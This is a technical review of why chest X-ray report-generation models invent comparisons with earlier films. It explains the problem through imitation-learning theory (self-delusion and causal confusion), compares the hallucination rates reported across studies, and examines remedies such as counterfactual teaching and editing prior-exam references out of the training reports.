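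Some evaluations avoid the problem by excluding cases in which the radiologist made comparisons with earlier films. The Seoul study by Lim and colleagues excluded all 19 such patients, so its models were never judged against a reference that relied on such comparisons. This removed few patients in Seoul, but the same rule would discard about three quarters of the Boston reports.

Keeping only patients with no earlier exam in MIMIC-CXR doesn't remove all comparisons from the training reports either. Among such patients with a single frontal image, Wang and colleagues still found comparisons in 39.9% of the training reports. The radiologists could consult scans and older films that the dataset leaves out.

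### Newer models with a single image

The Seoul study is also the best recent measurement of medical models. Three chest radiologists read every report without knowing who or what had written it. They flagged unsupported content in 17.4% of readings for Microsoft's MAIRA-2, 12.3% for MedVersa, 11.0% for Lingshu, 5.4% for MedGemma and 0.3% for AIRead, a commercial system. The figure for the radiologists' own reports was 0.1%, a single reading. Both senior authors list an affiliation with the company that makes AIRead.

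These rates cover references to side views, patient history and measurements as well as comparisons, so the rate for comparisons alone must be lower. Even the combined rates are far below the figures for the older models. Better training may be one reason, and the patients may be another, because a model may be less likely to write "unchanged" about a first emergency film than about a film of a patient with several tubes in place. Longer reports don't seem to lead to more of these references. MedGemma's reports had a median of 275 words and MAIRA-2's had 19, yet the readers flagged MedGemma's less than a third as often.

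There is less evidence for general-purpose models. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) gave 856 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both of which now have successors. When the prompt asked for a description of all visible findings, a keyword check found errors in 86.9% of GPT-5.1's answers and 95.7% of Gemini's. But the check looked only for invented and missed findings, so it would count "stable pleural effusion" as correct if the patient had fluid around the lung.

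Wang and Li also had a language model sort errors into eight types, none of them specific to comparisons. That model could see the radiologist's report, so it might well accept the word "unchanged" if the radiologist had also used it.

Their results therefore do not show how often general models invent comparisons. These models may do so less often than models trained to copy radiologists, because they learn from far more than hospital reports and the prompt asked only about what was visible. Running a classifier like DiscBERT on the answers Wang and Li already collected would give a first estimate.

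### The rates side by side

All the models in this table wrote from current images only, without a prior exam.

| Study | Model | Dataset and section | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quigley and colleagues, 2023 | RadTex | MIMIC-CXR, findings and impression | Pattern search | 43.0% of reports |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2024 | Their original model | MIMIC-CXR, findings and impression | 43-word list | 51.6% of 1,383 reports |
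| Banerjee and colleagues, 2024 | Same model | Same, 33 studies | Radiologist or resident | 33% of reports |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Six earlier open models | MIMIC-CXR, findings | DiscBERT, four kinds of content | 54.9% to 91.7% of reports |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | LLM-RG4 | MIMIC-CXR, findings | DiscBERT, four kinds of content | 1.5% of reports |
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | PromptMRG | MIMIC-CXR, findings | The word "unchanged" | 24.4% of reports |
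| Park and colleagues, 2025 | RA-RRG | MIMIC-CXR, findings | The word "unchanged" | 0.03% of reports |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | BiomedGPT | MIMIC-CXR, impression | Classifier | Average probability 0.24 |
| Lim and colleagues, 2026 | Five medical models | Seoul emergency patients, full report | Three radiologists, any unsupported content | 0.3% to 17.4% of readings |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable enough to rank the models. An average probability of 0.24 doesn't mean that 24% of reports contain a comparison, and a findings section and an impression offer different numbers of chances to make one. The models' inputs also differ. Banerjee and colleagues' model received the comparison section of the radiologist's report where there was one, so its input sometimes included evidence that an earlier exam existed.

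The measured rate depends heavily on the method. Two of the studies tested PromptMRG on findings sections for MIMIC-CXR images. DiscBERT flagged 89.6% of PromptMRG's reports, while Park and colleagues found the word "unchanged" in 24.4%. Both figures can be correct, because Park and colleagues counted 18 keywords separately and don't give the share of reports with at least one. "Unchanged" was the most frequent, but "previous" appeared in 22.7% of PromptMRG's reports, "similar" in 15.7% and "again" in 12.9%. It is safer to compare models within a study. Park and colleagues found "unchanged" in only one of RA-RRG's 3,858 reports, compared with 24.4% of PromptMRG's.

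## When the model treats its own invented comparison as evidence

After a model invents a comparison and writes "unchanged", it continues as if a radiologist had written the word. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) attributes this self-delusion to confusing watching an expert act with acting oneself, and explains it with a game.

### The prize and the frog

A prize is in one of two boxes, with equal probability, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows which box has the prize and opens it. A model learns from records of many such games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

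The model forecasts these games well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because this expert never opens the wrong box.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box the player opens. Bayes' rule gives

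P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

The calculation for box 2 gives the same result. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1 whichever box it picks, although the real probability is 1/2.

P(θ|a) is the right quantity for someone who sees the expert open box a. If the model picked the box itself, the right quantity is P(θ|do(a)), where do(a) marks an intervention, meaning that something outside the original process set the action. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Causal Machine Learning* with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. A farmer who finds that the sprinkler has run for a long time can infer something about the season, but not if he has just switched it on himself, because the season didn't cause it to run.

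The model's random pick likewise had nothing to do with where the prize was, so P(θ|do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, and

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

with the sum running over the two positions of the prize. The pick still affects what happens next, since the player gets whatever is in the box. It just isn't evidence about what was in the box beforehand. If the model could see θ, the two calculations would agree, because there would be nothing left to infer.

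In this game, feedback comes too late for the model to correct its mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game, a five-armed bandit, in which feedback could correct the mistake. The player repeatedly pulls one of five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert is told which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator isn't told which arm is best, but its input includes the payouts.

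Two versions of the imitator each ran three times, with twenty rounds per run. The version that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on the best arm in only one run. In another, it pulled the same poor arm 19 times out of 20, although that arm gave a reward only five times. The version that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms early on. Over the last five rounds of its three runs, it chose the best arm 14 times out of 15.

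The payouts didn't help the first version because, in the simulation, even a losing pull doubles the odds that the arm is the best. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm over any other by six. A pull that pays nothing divides those odds by only three.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 rounds. In some settings the imitator picked an arm at random and kept repeating it to the end, so it was right one time in five. The problem arose in fewer settings when the expert made more mistakes, presumably because an unreliable expert's choice is weaker evidence. By the same reasoning, a model that imitates careful radiologists would give more weight to the word "unchanged", including when it wrote the word itself.

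### An old or a new effusion

In a report, the hidden fact is the patient's history. Suppose an image shows a pleural effusion that is equally likely to be new or old (already there on the earlier film). Suppose also that radiologists who have the earlier film write "unchanged" for 90% of old effusions and, by mistake, for 10% of new ones. Otherwise they write "new". They recommend further tests for 30% of old effusions and 90% of new ones, whichever word they wrote.

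If a radiologist has written "unchanged", the probability that the effusion is old is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the model wrote the word itself, the probability is still 0.5, because the model has learned nothing about the patient since it looked at the image. But it has only seen the word in radiologists' reports, so it continues as if the probability were 0.9, which affects the advice that follows.

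| Who wrote "unchanged" | Probability of "old" behind the next sentence | Chance that the next sentence recommends tests |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist with the earlier film | 0.9 | 36% |
| The model, after ordinary imitation training | 0.9 | 36% |
| The model, if it treated the word as an intervention | 0.5 | 60% |

The 36% is 0.9 × 30% plus 0.1 × 90%, and the 60% is the plain average of 30% and 90%.

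The same error makes the model more likely to mention "the prior radiograph" a sentence after it has written "unchanged".

Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal enough about the hidden fact. If the image alone made it 95% likely that the effusion was old, treating the model's own "unchanged" as evidence would raise that probability to 99.4%, which would hardly alter the advice. The effect is large when the current film shows little about the past, which is also when a radiologist most needs the earlier film.

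### Why a single report gets no worse

This error doesn't build up from sentence to sentence if the model has learned exactly the right probabilities and samples from them.

When the model samples each token from its probability given the earlier ones, the whole report is a sample from p(y|x), the average over what radiologists who saw different patient histories would have written. In the example, this is like tossing a coin to decide whether the effusion is old or new, then writing what a radiologist who saw that history would write. Half of the model's reports describe the effusion as "unchanged", and 36% of those recommend tests. The other half describe it as "new", and 84% of those recommend tests. Overall, 60% of the model's reports recommend tests, the same share as the radiologists' reports.

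The model's advice is much worse than radiologists' for the individual patient because the model cannot see the earlier film. Radiologists recommend tests for 90% of patients with new effusions, and the model does so for 60%. Treating its own "unchanged" as evidence does not explain the gap, since a model that gave the word no weight would also recommend tests for 60%.

Self-delusion makes the errors cluster, so a report that wrongly calls a new effusion "unchanged" will usually leave out the tests as well. A doctor may find such a report more convincing because it is consistent. The implied certainty also grows if a later sentence contains another comparison claim that is independent and equally informative. The probability of "old" implied by the text then rises from 0.9 to 0.988, while the share of reports that get the effusion's age wrong stays at one half.

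The bandit player did worse because it gave too little weight to the payouts it kept receiving. A model writing a report receives no new information, because the image doesn't change as it writes.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest option, removes this protection. If slightly more than half of the effusions are old, the model writes "unchanged" for every patient. The probability of recommending tests is then about 36%, so it never recommends them. If the model treated its own word as an intervention, that probability would be about 59%, and it would recommend tests for every patient.

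Real models don't have exactly the right probabilities either. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had language models write long factual answers and checked each claim. After an unsupported claim, the next was more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest of four Qwen3 models and 1.71 in the largest. A perfect sampler's errors would also cluster, so these figures don't show that errors build up. But the share of unsupported claims also rose over the course of an answer, nearly doubling from about 21% in the largest model.

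Part of that rise may come from models stating the best-known facts first. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer the writing model away from tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, but only between one unsupported claim and the next. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the second errors. Errors in general text therefore seem to cause more errors, and the same may happen in generated X-ray reports.

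### Questions, confidence and the next report

Self-delusion does more damage when someone uses the finished text. Suppose the treating doctor reads the draft and asks the model how likely the effusion is to be old. From the image alone, the answer should be 50%. With the draft in the conversation, a self-deluded model answers 90%, and the doctor may take this as confirmation of the draft.

The model will also underweight what the doctor tells it. Suppose the doctor mentions a symptom that is three times as likely with a new effusion as with an old one. This should lower the probability of "old" from 50% to 25%. But the model starts from 90%, so the probability falls only to 75%, and the model still favours "old" when all the real evidence points to "new".

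Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured something similar in general language models. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Some prompts added advice from a second, fictitious model. Across all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt contained no advice, and so no new information, Gemma never changed an answer it could see.

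They also found an effect in the opposite direction. When the first answer was hidden, advice against it shifted Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. Even with the answer visible, Gemma changed it 39% of the time when given contrary advice. So the model will probably say it is sure if a doctor only asks, but it may well withdraw "unchanged", perhaps too readily, if the doctor objects.

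The simplest precaution is to ask the question in a new session that contains the image but not the draft. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 supported wrong answers with further false claims, yet when asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. If the comparison was invented, a new session can't show whether the effusion is old, but it at least returns the model's estimate to 50%.

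Models that reason before they answer may depend less on their earlier text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their past answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and this was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were unaffected, even when every past answer was wrong. But the numbers they needed were in the prompt, so they could recalculate each step. A report-writing model can't recompute what was on a film it never received, so reasoning could at most help it detect that it doesn't have the film.

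An invented comparison can also carry over into later reports. *Utilizing Longitudinal Chest X-Rays and Reports to Pre-Fill Radiology Reports* (2023) describes a model that drafts the current visit's findings from the previous visit's report and the old and new images. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that use earlier exams. Radiologists wrote all the previous reports in training archives like MIMIC-CXR. If a hospital later supplies a generated report instead, the model receives an invented claim that an effusion is "unchanged" as if it were a radiologist's observation. The next report may then describe the effusion as long-standing, and by the report after that, two earlier reports will support the invented comparison.

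*Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing this in radiology. The researchers built CXRMate, which Wang and colleagues later retrained on cleaned reports, and gave it either the radiologist's previous report or a generated one. The scores did not differ significantly across 1,624 studies and three training runs, and the researchers concluded that a generated previous report does no harm.

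But their scores could hardly have detected an inherited comparison. One of them, CheXbert, checks a report for 14 kinds of finding and ignores whether the finding has changed. In an example they print, the radiologist wrote that small effusions on both sides "have worsened". An older model's report described them as "unchanged" and still scored 0.857 out of 1. It is therefore still unknown whether invented comparisons pass from one generated report to the next. A researcher could test this by planting a false "unchanged" in the previous report and counting how often the next one repeats it.

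The longest route by which an invented comparison becomes evidence is through training data. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output enters the data for its successor, retraining will only confirm the delusions. They recommend treating a word written by the model and the same word from any other source as two entirely different symbols. For a hospital archive, this would mean recording who or what wrote each report, and ideally each sentence, since radiologists will edit some drafts and leave others alone.

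### Asking the expert after the model has chosen

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, a training method that removes self-delusion. It needs an expert who is present during training and knows the hidden fact. At each step, the learner assigns probabilities to the possible actions and takes one. The expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position, and the learner's penalty is the log loss on the expert's action. The expert's action is then discarded, and the game continues with the learner's own action in the history.

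The model might write "unchanged" in a report, and a radiologist who has the earlier film would then write the next sentence. In the effusion example, half of the effusions that the model calls "unchanged" are new, and the radiologist's sentences will reflect that. Over many cases, the model learns that its own "unchanged" doesn't predict what the radiologist writes next. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible learner ends up with the probabilities that treat its past actions as interventions.

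The procedure resembles DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, in which an expert also labels the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. But DAgger is meant for a different problem, in which a learner's small mistakes take it into situations missing from the expert's recordings, as when a car drifts towards the edge of the road. A learner that already predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger. Self-delusion affects even that learner, however much data it has, because the recordings tie each action to the hidden fact. In practice the two methods are closely related. Swamy and colleagues note that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to Forward, an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, when the penalty is log loss.

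A fixed archive of reports can't take the radiologist's place. If the model writes "unchanged" where the archived report says "new", the archive doesn't record how that radiologist would have continued from "unchanged". A developer could look for a different report that says "unchanged", but its author was probably describing an old effusion, so the word would again be linked to the patient's history. Ortega and colleagues point out that even an archive of every possible sequence would have the same limitation, and they describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

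This problem is smaller between reports than within one. The radiologist who reported on a patient's second visit never saw the model's draft for the first, so the archived second report doesn't depend on that draft. A developer can therefore give the model its own first draft as input and train it towards the radiologist's second report. In principle, the model will learn how little such drafts reveal about a patient's history. Nicolson and colleagues trained a version of CXRMate in roughly this way, to accustom it to generated reports. They rewarded similarity to the radiologist's report instead of using log loss, so the proof doesn't directly apply.

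Another option is to replace the expert with feedback on results. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were fixed, and only the experts knew the other five, which changed from game to game. In the records, the lock opened as soon as an expert had set the last switch, so the model learned to expect success after its own guesses too. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failures marked. Their measure of delusion, the distance between the predicted and the true chance that the lock would open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

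These games came with their results, which generated text usually lacks, so this is consistent with the warning about retraining on generated text. A radiology version would need someone to check each comparison claim against the earlier film. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

The further training raised the model's success rate at opening the padlock only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%. It taught the model to treat its guesses as guesses but didn't give it the last five digits.

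### What a cured model would write

A report-writing model without self-delusion would still write "unchanged" in half of the effusion reports, because counterfactual teaching leaves the first comparison claim at its average probability. Unlike a self-deluded model, it would then continue to treat the age of the effusion as unknown.

This could make reports contradict themselves. The findings section might call the effusion unchanged and the impression call it new. Under the formula of Ortega and colleagues, the earlier word stays in the context, so the next sentence still has to follow from it, but the word no longer counts as evidence about the patient. How often the model contradicted itself would depend on how radiologists continue from a statement they know to be false. Most would delete it, which a model that writes strictly from left to right can't do.

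Neither kind of report is much use to a doctor. A model that treats its invented comparison as evidence gives advice that fits an invented history, while one that no longer does this may give advice that doesn't fit its own findings. Both problems start with the word "unchanged". If the model describes the size and position of the effusion without claiming a comparison, its later sentences have no invented history to build on or contradict.

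## When the model infers change from misleading cues in the current image

A breathing tube in a chest film suggests that the patient has been in hospital for a while and probably has earlier films. A model can learn to write "unchanged" when a film shows a tube, although the radiologist wrote the word after comparing two images. This is called causal confusion, where an imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it.

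### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two neural networks learn to drive by copying a human. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings. The first network therefore learns to brake when the light is on.

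Both networks predict the recorded driver accurately, but only the second drives well on the road. The first doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. Tests on recorded drives can't reveal this fault, since the human's braking always switches the light on at the right time. The network needs to learn what the driver would do if somebody else switched the light on, written do(light on), and in that case the driver would keep driving.

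De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control problems (driving a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games. In each task, one imitator received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or a symbol on the screen. The other received random noise or the ordinary screen instead. The imitators that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that received the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored lower when it played.

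The same pattern appeared in a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. An imitator that also received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better, but it covered 46% less distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to find out which inputs the expert responds to. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, so each subset is a hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions. They then either run the network with different subsets and record the rewards, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions. They use a regression on the results to choose the best subset. In the two control problems, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find the right one.

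In the Atari games, the method helped when it used trial runs but not when it questioned the expert. It also needs inputs that represent causes and cues separately. Pixels don't, so for the games a second network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) later removed the need for an expert or a reward by varying the system's starting state, but they too tested their method on simple control problems.

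Causal confusion also occurs when models learn goals instead of actions. Kaddour and colleagues describe robot experiments by Tien and colleagues in which models learned a reward from people's preferences between examples of behaviour. These models relied on misleading cues even when trained on many preferences.

### A hint without the cause

Unlike the driving network, which would do better with one input removed, the report-writing model needs an input it doesn't have. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) suggests a way to connect the two cases. It treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. In radiology, the common cause is the patient's illness and hospital stay, which lead to both earlier films and tubes. The model can see the tubes but not the earlier films that the radiologist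 responds to.

If a developer covers the dashboard, the driving network's input still shows the pedestrian, but editing the tube out of the X-ray leaves the report-writing model with no better evidence of change. The method of de Haan and colleagues would fail here because no subset of the model's inputs contains the earlier film.

Log loss rewards the model for using the tube. In the earlier effusion example, 80% of the radiologists had a prior exam, and knowing which ones did would have reduced the loss by 0.72 bits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the films show a tube, and that the radiologist had a prior exam for 98% of those and 62% of the others. Using the tube reduces the loss by 0.17 of those 0.72 bits. The model then makes a comparison in 98% of its reports on patients with tubes and 62% of the others. The total number of invented comparisons stays the same, but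 more of them are about the sickest patients.

This cue keeps working for longer than the brake light does. Writing "unchanged" doesn't put a tube into a patient, so the link between tubes and earlier films will hold for new patients at the same hospital. The link breaks when the mix of patients changes, because someone who arrives by ambulance with a breathing tube already in place may have no earlier film.

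*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes a similar problem with chest drains in models that diagnose pneumothorax. Doctors usually insert a drain after the pneumothorax is found, so the drain results from the diagnosis much as the brake light results from braking. A model that relies on drains scores well on tests but does worse on patients without drains, who are still waiting for treatment.

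The report-writing model also sees its own previous words, just as some of de Haan's imitators saw the previous action. A radiologist who has called the heart "unchanged" is more likely to use the word again for the lungs, so the model may repeat it just because it has already written it. This overlaps with self-delusion, but the driving network could have avoided its mistake by looking at the road, while the player in the prize-and-frog game had no way to see where the prize was.

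### How much one film reveals

The latest film alone provides very little information about whether a finding is new. In *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection*, Işık and Eren (2026) used pairs of films from 14,043 patients in MIMIC-CXR, with the films in each pair taken at most 180 days apart. Their model classified each finding as new, resolved, present in both films or absent from both. One version received both films, and the other received the latest film twice.

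The study scored the models by AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For identifying new pleural effusions, the single-film version scored 0.80, against 0.83 for the version with both films. The single-film version could have scored that well just by detecting effusions, because the test compared new effusions with all other cases, and most of those patients had no effusion in the latest film. Based on the study's counts, a model that detected every effusion and guessed whether it was new would score 0.93.

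When Işık and Eren compared new effusions only with old ones, the single-film version scored 0.50 and the two-film version scored 0.81. Across the seven findings with the most data, the single-film version scored between 0.45 and 0.53 on this test. It was slightly better at telling whether a finding had cleared up or had never been there, scoring 0.60 for fluid in the lungs and 0.56 for an enlarged heart, but it was close to chance for most other findings.

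The type of view did provide a cue in one case. Patients often move from bedside films to standing ones as they recover. When the view had changed between the two films in a pair, the single-film version scored 0.65 at telling whether tubes and other devices had been removed or had never been there, compared with 0.41 when the view was the same. It presumably did better because a change of view meant that a standing film had followed a bedside one.

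These results may slightly understate what a film reveals, because Işık and Eren trained the model on the four-way task and not specifically to tell new findings from old. They also took their labels from reports and counted unmentioned findings as absent. Since every patient had an earlier film, the study did not measure how well a tube or a surgical wire predicts that a patient has an earlier film.

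A model can predict many of the radiologist's words about change without knowing a finding's age. Bannur, Hyland and colleagues built BioViL-T, which can take an earlier film as well as the current one (*Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, 2023). They scored how well the words about change in its reports matched those in the radiologists' reports. The model scored 17.5 with the earlier film and that film's report, and 13.7 with neither. It therefore reached more than three quarters of the higher score without any comparison. Some of that may come from hints in the image, but a model can also get matches by using common phrases.

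### Findings that look old

A radiologist can sometimes tell from one film that a finding is old. A rib fracture may have healed, or a nodule may contain so much calcium that it must have been there for years. Wires in the breastbone show that the patient has had chest surgery. A model that learns to recognise these signs can legitimately infer the past from them, and "old healed fracture" is a good description of what the image shows.

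"Unchanged" also implies a comparison. Someone who reads "calcified nodule, probably old" may still ask for the earlier film, but "unchanged nodule" suggests that a radiologist has already checked it for growth.

Radiologists who have the earlier film often write "unchanged" about a nodule that looks old, so a model trained to imitate their reports learns to write "unchanged" about such nodules too. But the model sees only the current image, which at most supports "probably old."

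### Whether models use the earlier film

A model that receives both films may still rely on cues in the current one. Bannur and colleagues tested this by hiding words in reports and having BioViL-T predict them with and without the earlier film. They measured how much the earlier film helped with each word by how much log loss rose when they removed it. Loss rose most for words about progression, especially "persist", "improving", "remains", "unchanged" and "residual". It did not rise consistently for words in other categories, such as anatomy.

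This is close to a word-by-word estimate of I(Y;Z|X), the information about the report that only the prior exam supplies, but it is probably too high. When there is no earlier film, BioViL-T uses a placeholder learned from 55,300 training examples without one. If researchers remove a film that exists, the placeholder wrongly indicates that the patient has none, which makes "unchanged" seem less likely than it should. Some of the extra loss comes from this false signal rather than the missing details. The test still shows that BioViL-T uses the earlier film, mainly for the words that should depend on it.

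Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays*, swapped the order of the two X-rays. A finding that had improved should then count as worse, and a stable one should stay stable. They trained BioViL-T to choose between improved, worse and stable. It was right 60.1% of the time in the original order and 53.1% in reverse, but right in both orders for only 42.2% of cases. Without training on change labels, it got both right 11.8% of the time, about the same as random guessing (11.1%).

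Ko and colleagues then trained the model on both orders. This raised the share of cases it got right in both orders to 57.4%, and accuracy in the original order rose to 64.1%. They had to introduce the reversed films gradually, because a model that sees them from the start may learn to call everything stable, an answer that remains consistent when the order is reversed.

A model can give consistent answers without comparing the films. Suppose it looks only at the second film and answers "worse" if the effusion is large and "better" if it is small. If a small effusion has grown into a large one, the model will be right in both orders. A stricter test would replace the earlier film with one that shows a larger or smaller effusion and check whether the answer changes. Ko and colleagues also caution that recovery doesn't always look like deterioration in reverse.

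Models have particular trouble recognising when nothing has changed. Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CheXTemporal*, tested five existing models on pairs of films without further training. BioViL-T, the best of them, answered "stable" in 111 cases, while the radiologists did so in 509. Radiologists also find this judgement hard. When a second radiologist reviewed 305 cases, the two agreed on only 54.8%, and most disagreements were about whether anything had changed.

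Report-writing models show the opposite pattern. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) tested seven, and all did much better on findings that had not changed than on those that had improved or worsened. These models learned from reports in which "no change" is the most common comparison, so they can get many stable cases right by writing "no change" by default. A high score on stable findings is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared two films.

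A model's design can also weaken the influence of the earlier film. *CheXGround* (2026) found that letting the model use the earlier film while processing the current one wasn't enough, because features of the current film still dominated.

### When imitation can succeed despite hidden causes

Imitation can still work when the expert sees more than the imitator, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) sets out when it is safe. In the paper's example, drones film motorway traffic from above, and a model learns from the footage when to accelerate. The drivers also respond to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drones can't see. In a simple version with only yes-or-no variables, the drivers always succeed, while a model that copies them as closely as the footage allows succeeds half the time.

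Their condition uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Let A be the expert's action, R the result we care about and S a set of inputs that the imitator can see. Imitation can succeed if and only if there is some S for which A and R are independent given S once the arrows leading out of A are deleted. This means that once we know S, the expert's choice must give us no further information about the result, except through the choice's own effects. When such an S exists, the imitator should copy p(A|S).

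Suppose the result is whether a sentence in the report is true. The prior exam influences whether the radiologist writes "unchanged" and determines whether that is true. Nothing in the current film removes this link, so the condition fails. Even a visible tube doesn't remove it, because two patients with the same tube can have different histories.

The condition holds for "no pneumothorax" if the current film shows whether there is one. An earlier film may affect how the radiologist phrases the sentence, but not whether it is true. Similarly, the model can't see why a radiologist habitually writes "clear lungs" instead of "no consolidation", but the habit is harmless because both phrases are equally true.

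When the condition fails, the diagram alone can't guarantee that imitation will succeed, but Zhang and colleagues show that the probabilities in the data sometimes still make it possible. Those probabilities can't help a model imitate the use of "unchanged" if the same current film is compatible with different histories. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to series of actions, which is closer to writing a report word by word.

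### Three failures and their cures

Missing information, misleading cues and self-delusion can all affect the same report, but each needs different data to fix. For example, if tubes no longer influenced the model, it would still invent comparisons, but they would be spread evenly across patients.

| Failure | Cause | Sign in a report | Data that would cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The radiologist saw a prior exam that the model did not receive | Comparison claims about as often as in radiologists' reports, with the direction of change little better than a guess | The prior exam as an input, or training reports that contain only what the current film can support |
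| Misleading cue | Tubes, wires or a bedside view often accompany comparisons but do not cause them | More comparison claims for patients with these cues, including patients with no prior exam | Many films that break the link, such as patients with tubes but no prior exam, and patients with a prior exam but no tubes |
| Own output taken as evidence | In training, the preceding words always came from someone who knew the patient's history | Later sentences that fit the invented history, such as no recommendation for tests after a false "unchanged" | Continuations of the model's own drafts by a radiologist who has the prior exam |

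## Removing comparisons from the training text or suppressing them after training

If models invent comparisons because they reproduce what radiologists wrote, editing the reports they learn from should change their output, even if the images and the network stay the same. Kang and colleagues point out that "new from prior exam" is appropriate when a radiologist has the earlier films, but unsupported when a model writes it without them. A developer can fix this mismatch by giving the model the earlier exam or by removing comparisons from the training text. A developer can also leave the text alone and suppress comparisons later, by training the model further, changing its internal activity as it writes, or withholding some of its reports.

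### Editing the reports

Ramesh and colleagues removed the references to prior exams from 103 reports by hand. They used four fifths of these reports to train automatic editors and the rest to test them.

In one editor, a classifier picked out the sentences that mentioned a prior exam, and GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, rewrote them. The classifier was used to save money, since sending every sentence in MIMIC-CXR to GPT-3 would have cost an estimated $92,000, compared with $16,560 for the selected ones. The other editor, GILBERT, labelled each word "keep" or "remove" and deleted those labelled "remove".

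GILBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the GPT-3 method. The test compared the words each method removed with those the researchers removed by hand, so it counted some harmless rephrasing against GPT-3. It also used only about 20 reports. Ramesh and colleagues chose GILBERT, which was also cheaper, and ran it on all 226,759 reports.

The number of keywords that suggest a comparison fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining keywords were harmless, as in "degenerative changes", but the editor also removed some kinds of comparison much more thoroughly than others.

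| Keyword | Before editing | After editing | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30,915 | 12,956 | 42% |
| Stable | 23,837 | 9,191 | 39% |
| Decreased | 5,843 | 1,768 | 30% |
| Improve | 18,230 | 3,153 | 17% |
| Worse | 9,651 | 490 | 5% |

(These counts are lower than those for whole reports, presumably because they cover only the impression, the section that Ramesh and colleagues wanted their model to write.)

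"Unchanged" and "stable" together were about six times as common as "worse" before the reports were edited, and 45 times as common afterwards. A model that imitated the edited reports would make fewer comparisons, but a larger share of those would be falsely reassuring.

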